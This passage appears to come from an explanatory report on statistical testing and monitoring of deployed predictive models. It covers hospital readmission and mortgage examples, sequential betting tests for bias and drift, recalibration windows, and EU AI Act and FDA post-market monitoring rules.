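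Nubank's simulated customers were also much wordier than real ones. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. The bank's experts correctly identified 84% of real conversations and 70% of simulated ones. The simulation still helped to choose an agent that later did better with customers in a live trial, so a test can be useful for comparing versions even when experts can usually tell its conversations from real ones.

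## Which evidence says more about future reliability?

The hospital's March test measured the model's average error on one year of its own records. Results from other hospitals and other years are better evidence of how the model will perform in June, and results from June are better still. Each kind of evidence is harder to collect than the last, and the June results become available only after patients have started to depend on the model.

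### Results by site and period

Suppose a company tests the readmission model on 1,000 patients at each of eight hospitals and finds these average errors, in percentage points:

+2.5, +1.5, +1.0, +0.5, 0, −0.5, −2.0, −3.0.

The overall average is zero. Treated as a single sample of 8,000 patients, the results give a 95% interval of ±0.8 points, so the model would pass even an equivalence test with a margin of one point. But a ninth hospital needs to know how far its own result could be from that average. For k sites, the 95% prediction interval is

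average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the sites' results (1.8 points here) and t comes from the t distribution (2.36 for eight sites). The interval is ±4.5 points. Testing ten times as many patients at each hospital would narrow it only to about ±3.7, because the hospitals really do differ. With three hospitals and the same spread, it would be ±9.0.

The formula assumes that the ninth hospital resembles the other eight as much as they resemble each other. It works less well for time periods than for sites, because neighbouring quarters tend to have similar errors, so eight quarters provide less information than eight independent results.

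Separate monthly results can also suggest changes that didn't happen. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay their loans early. The models' AUC, which measures how well they rank borrowers, rose and fell from month to month. Xu simulated the same months with a fixed relationship between scores and repayments, keeping the real loans and number of repayments. The simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in one model's AUC from 2004 to 2015, with a 95% interval of 57% to 100%. Most of the movement in monthly AUC may therefore come from the mix of loans and chance.

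### Varying the conditions on purpose

Testers can sometimes change the conditions themselves rather than wait for them to change. Karvonen and Marks did this by adding a real company's details to their hiring test.

The number of tests needed depends on how many details the testers vary. Five details with three settings each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A well-chosen set of 18, less than a tenth of the total, includes every pair of settings. Testers can use it to look for problems that two details cause together, but they may miss a problem that requires three.

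Varying the test conditions is easy with a language model, because testers can write as many versions of a request as they like. The hospital can't observe what would have happened to last year's patients in a milder flu season, but it can leave one ward or season out of the fitting data, test the model on it, and repeat this for each of the others. Neither method covers a condition that nobody thought to vary and that the records don't contain, such as the closure of a nearby clinic.

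### Forecasts published before release

A developer who believes that a test predicts later errors can publish the prediction before release. To be checkable, it has to name the measure, the population, the dates and the scoring rule. The natural benchmark is a forecast of no change from the previous version or period:

skill = 1 − (loss of the forecast / loss of the no-change forecast).

A skill of zero means the forecast was no better than assuming no change. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 had roughly zero skill overall.

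A forecast of no change can be hard to beat. Rossi compares it with a standard model that predicts the pound-dollar exchange rate from interest rates. In monthly data starting in 1973, the mean squared error was 0.0245 for the no-change forecast and 0.0249 for the model. The model did better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards, so a forecasting method that beats the benchmark for one release may not beat it for the next. The choice of benchmark also matters. In yearly data on US share returns, some economic predictors beat a no-change forecast in certain periods, but none beat the long-run average. A developer could publish comparisons with both benchmarks.

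A developer needs many forecasts to show real skill. If the developer predicts 20 independent rates, at least 15 of the forecasts must be closer than the benchmark to pass a one-sided 5% test. A method with a 60% chance of being closer on each rate would pass only 13% of the time.

### Rolling windows and repeated looks

Rossi's rolling-window test uses the largest of many results. That maximum tends to be high even for an unbiased forecaster, so the test needs a higher critical value than a single test would, which makes a brief or small bias harder to detect. Each window is also centred on the date it describes, so with ten-year windows the result for any date requires five years of data after it. The test is therefore useful for judging a completed record but too slow to warn of a new bias.

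Analysts who monitor a system in use collect more data over time, and each time they test it, an unbiased model could fail by chance. If the hospital ran an ordinary 5% test every month on all the data so far, an unbiased model would have about a 25% chance of failing at least once in 20 months. With enough months, it would almost certainly fail.

### Monitoring as a bet against "no bias"

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that auditors can check after every case. Imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a system treats two groups differently. At each step she sees one output for each group:

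new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (output for group 0 − output for group 1)].

The auditor has to choose the stake λ before she sees the outputs. If the groups have the same average output, every bet is fair and her expected wealth stays at 1. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, because if it were higher, she could stop on reaching 20 and her expected wealth would be above 1. For a false alarm rate of at most α, she therefore raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, and she can check it as often as she likes.

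The hospital can apply the same method to the forecast error, y − f, instead of the difference between groups. In this run, the sceptic bets with λ = 0.5 that the model's estimates are too low.

| Patient | Stated probability | Returned | Error | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.925 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | +0.60 | 1.300 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.975 | 1.17 |
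| 4 | 25% | Yes | +0.75 | 1.375 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.875 | 1.41 |

After five patients, her wealth is still far below 20. For a small bias δ and errors with standard deviation σ, the best stake is about δ/σ², and the logarithm of wealth then grows by about δ²/(2σ²) per patient. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the delay by dividing log(1/α) by this average gain. At a 5% false alarm rate, that gives

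patients before the alarm ≈ 2 × ln(20) × σ²/δ² ≈ 6 × σ²/δ².

The table uses the hospital's σ of 0.35 and assumes 1,000 discharges a month.

| True bias | Patients before the alarm | Time | Returns the model failed to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | 9 days | 15 |
| 3 points | 800 | 3½ weeks | 24 |
| 1 point | 7,300 | 7 months | 73 |
| 0.5 points | 29,000 | 2½ years | 150 |

The hospital has to add 30 days to each of these times, because it can't score a prediction sooner. Smaller biases cause more errors in total before the alarm, since they go undetected for so much longer.

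These delays are for a sceptic who already knows the size and direction of the bias. Chugg and colleagues' rule starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each result. For a gap of Δ between groups, they prove that the expected delay is at most proportional to

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)).

With a three-point gap and an α of 5%, the logarithm is 10, compared with ln(20) = 3 in the simpler formula. Having to learn the stake can therefore lengthen the delay substantially.

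A bias that begins late takes longer to detect if the stake is fixed. A sceptic who has bet on a three-point bias through 1,000 unbiased patients will typically have about 0.025 left, and will then need about 1,800 biased patients to reach 20, instead of the 800 needed if the bias had been present from the start. Starting a new bet every month avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee. A single bet has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas Xu's monthly version guarantees an average of at least 20 months before one.

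An auditor may also want to ignore biases too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues allow for a tolerance ε by subtracting it from the difference in each bet, but the time needed to detect a bias of Δ then depends on Δ − ε. With a tolerance of two points, a three-point bias takes about as long to detect as a one-point bias would with no tolerance.

The hospital also needs an interval for the size of the bias, which could be large even if no alarm has sounded. Analysts can construct intervals that stay valid however often they check the data, but these are at least one and a half times as wide as ordinary ones. For the 1,000 patients in March, such an interval would be about ±3.4 points instead of ±2.2.

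### How well the betting test works

In Chugg and colleagues' experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test stayed within its guaranteed false alarm rate and was usually the fastest test. An ordinary test repeated on each new batch was occasionally faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%.

*Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar difference when monitoring for changes in the AI graders that score language models' answers. An uncorrected rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams in one data set and 67% in another. The betting test raised false alarms on 3% and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

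*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) extends the method to calibration. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several bets is also a valid bet, even if the bets depend on each other. The hospital could therefore run one bet for each of ten wards and watch the average. If only one ward had a bias and the other nine bets had lost everything, the wealth from that ward's bet would have to reach 200 for the average to reach 20. That takes about 1.8 times as long as reaching 20 with a single bet.

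Outside auditors can run sequential tests too. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the auditor sends cases from a fixed pool to the deployed system and stops once the evidence is sufficient. Because the pool is fixed, this can reveal a change in the model but not in the people it serves.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a betting test to monitor a program that corrects forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use. Their test assumes that the order of the scores it monitors carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, while a valid 5% test would have raised one in no more than seven runs on average.

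Some of those alarms may have been correct, because Han and Qu don't claim that the real data were free of drift. But when they fed the whole system artificial data without drift, all 60 runs raised an alarm. The system's own scores had broken the test's assumption, although the experiment didn't show which part of the system was responsible.

Each alarm also automatically made the program adapt faster, and during one disturbance in the weather data this made the squared error 12 times as large as without the monitor. A simpler rule that limited the influence of isolated extreme values worked much better and didn't depend on the guarantee. A team can look for such problems by running its monitor on data known to contain no change, and by having a person review alarms before the system responds.

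### Recalibrating on recent data

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the right response depends on what it is. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers repay early, so a model's predictions become too low even if it still ranks borrowers as well as before. Xu's monitor separates how many borrowers repay from which ones do. Given the number of repayments in a month, the probability that a particular set of loans accounts for them is proportional to

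exp(β × sum of the scores in that set),

where the scores are log odds and β is the calibration slope. The calibration intercept cancels out, because it affects every set of that size equally. If only the level has changed, the lender can adjust the intercept. If the slope has changed, someone needs to review the model.

Xu compared a model retrained every January on the latest ten years of data with models that stayed fixed. Retraining kept the slope of the predictions closer to the ideal of 1. Between 2004 and 2015, the slope was 0.88 for the retrained model and 0.71 for one fixed in 2003. Retraining did little to improve the level of the predictions. In monitoring that began in January 2016, the level alarm first sounded in January 2018 for both the retrained model and one fixed in 2015. The alarm was above its threshold in 69 of the 116 months for the retrained model and 70 for the fixed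 one. A ten-year window may be too long to follow waves of refinancing.

A shorter window has the opposite problem. Suppose the bias in the hospital's forecasts of emergency arrivals grows by d patients a day, and the analysts estimate it from the last n errors. Their estimate is then out of date by about d × n/2, and its expected squared error is

σ²/n + (d × n/2)²,

which is smallest when n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3). With a σ of 10 patients and a drift of 0.05 patients a day, the best window is 43 days.

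| Window | Error from noise | Error from old data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.2 patients | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 43 days | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 200 days | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In practice, nobody knows d. Rossi describes alternatives such as choosing the window that worked best on recent data, giving older data steadily less weight, or averaging the forecasts from many windows. In simulations, averaging did well, especially when breaks were small and hard to detect. Even after a known break, discarding all the earlier data isn't always best, because the few cases since then may give a very noisy estimate.

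The fastest correction adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the errors are independent, this changes the expected squared error from σ² + b² to 2σ², so it helps only when the bias b is larger than σ, which is ten patients for the arrivals forecasts. Recalibration also needs an out-of-sample test, as Croushore's failed corrections of economic forecasts show.

### What the law requires after release

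The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Article 3 of the Act, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. Each provider must have a written monitoring plan.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines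 in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

The monitoring duty may not have been postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the duty has applied to AI in certain regulated products since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear what the duty can require until they apply.

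The regulation also dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template. Providers must still have a monitoring system and plan, but the European Commission will issue only guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. This will leave providers considerable freedom to decide how often to test and how small a bias to look for.

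Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. This leaves a gap, because a system can become more biased when its users or surroundings change, even if its design doesn't.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing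 and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

This makes it easier to retrain a model as patients change. However, the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw, and testing each update on old records would have the same weakness as the hospital's March test.

### When waiting for evidence is too costly

Monitoring requires outcomes, which can take far longer to observe than the hospital's 30 days. A lender may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay. Ulichney and Coston propose a method that needs no outcomes from the new site, but it can't detect a change in risk among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

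An alarm that needs several failures to trigger also comes too late when a single failure could cause serious harm, such as a death. A gradual release limits the damage but slows detection. Suppose a chat model fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations. With a million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. If the developer first released the model to 1% of users, the failure would occur about once every ten days, and two weeks without one would be weak evidence of safety.

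Pre-release checks are therefore still necessary, particularly for large faults, which they detect easily. A ten-point bias is about nine standard errors in the hospital's March test, so a model with that bias would almost certainly fail the test before anyone used it. With monitoring alone, the hospital would discharge about 1,000 patients before it could score its first prediction.
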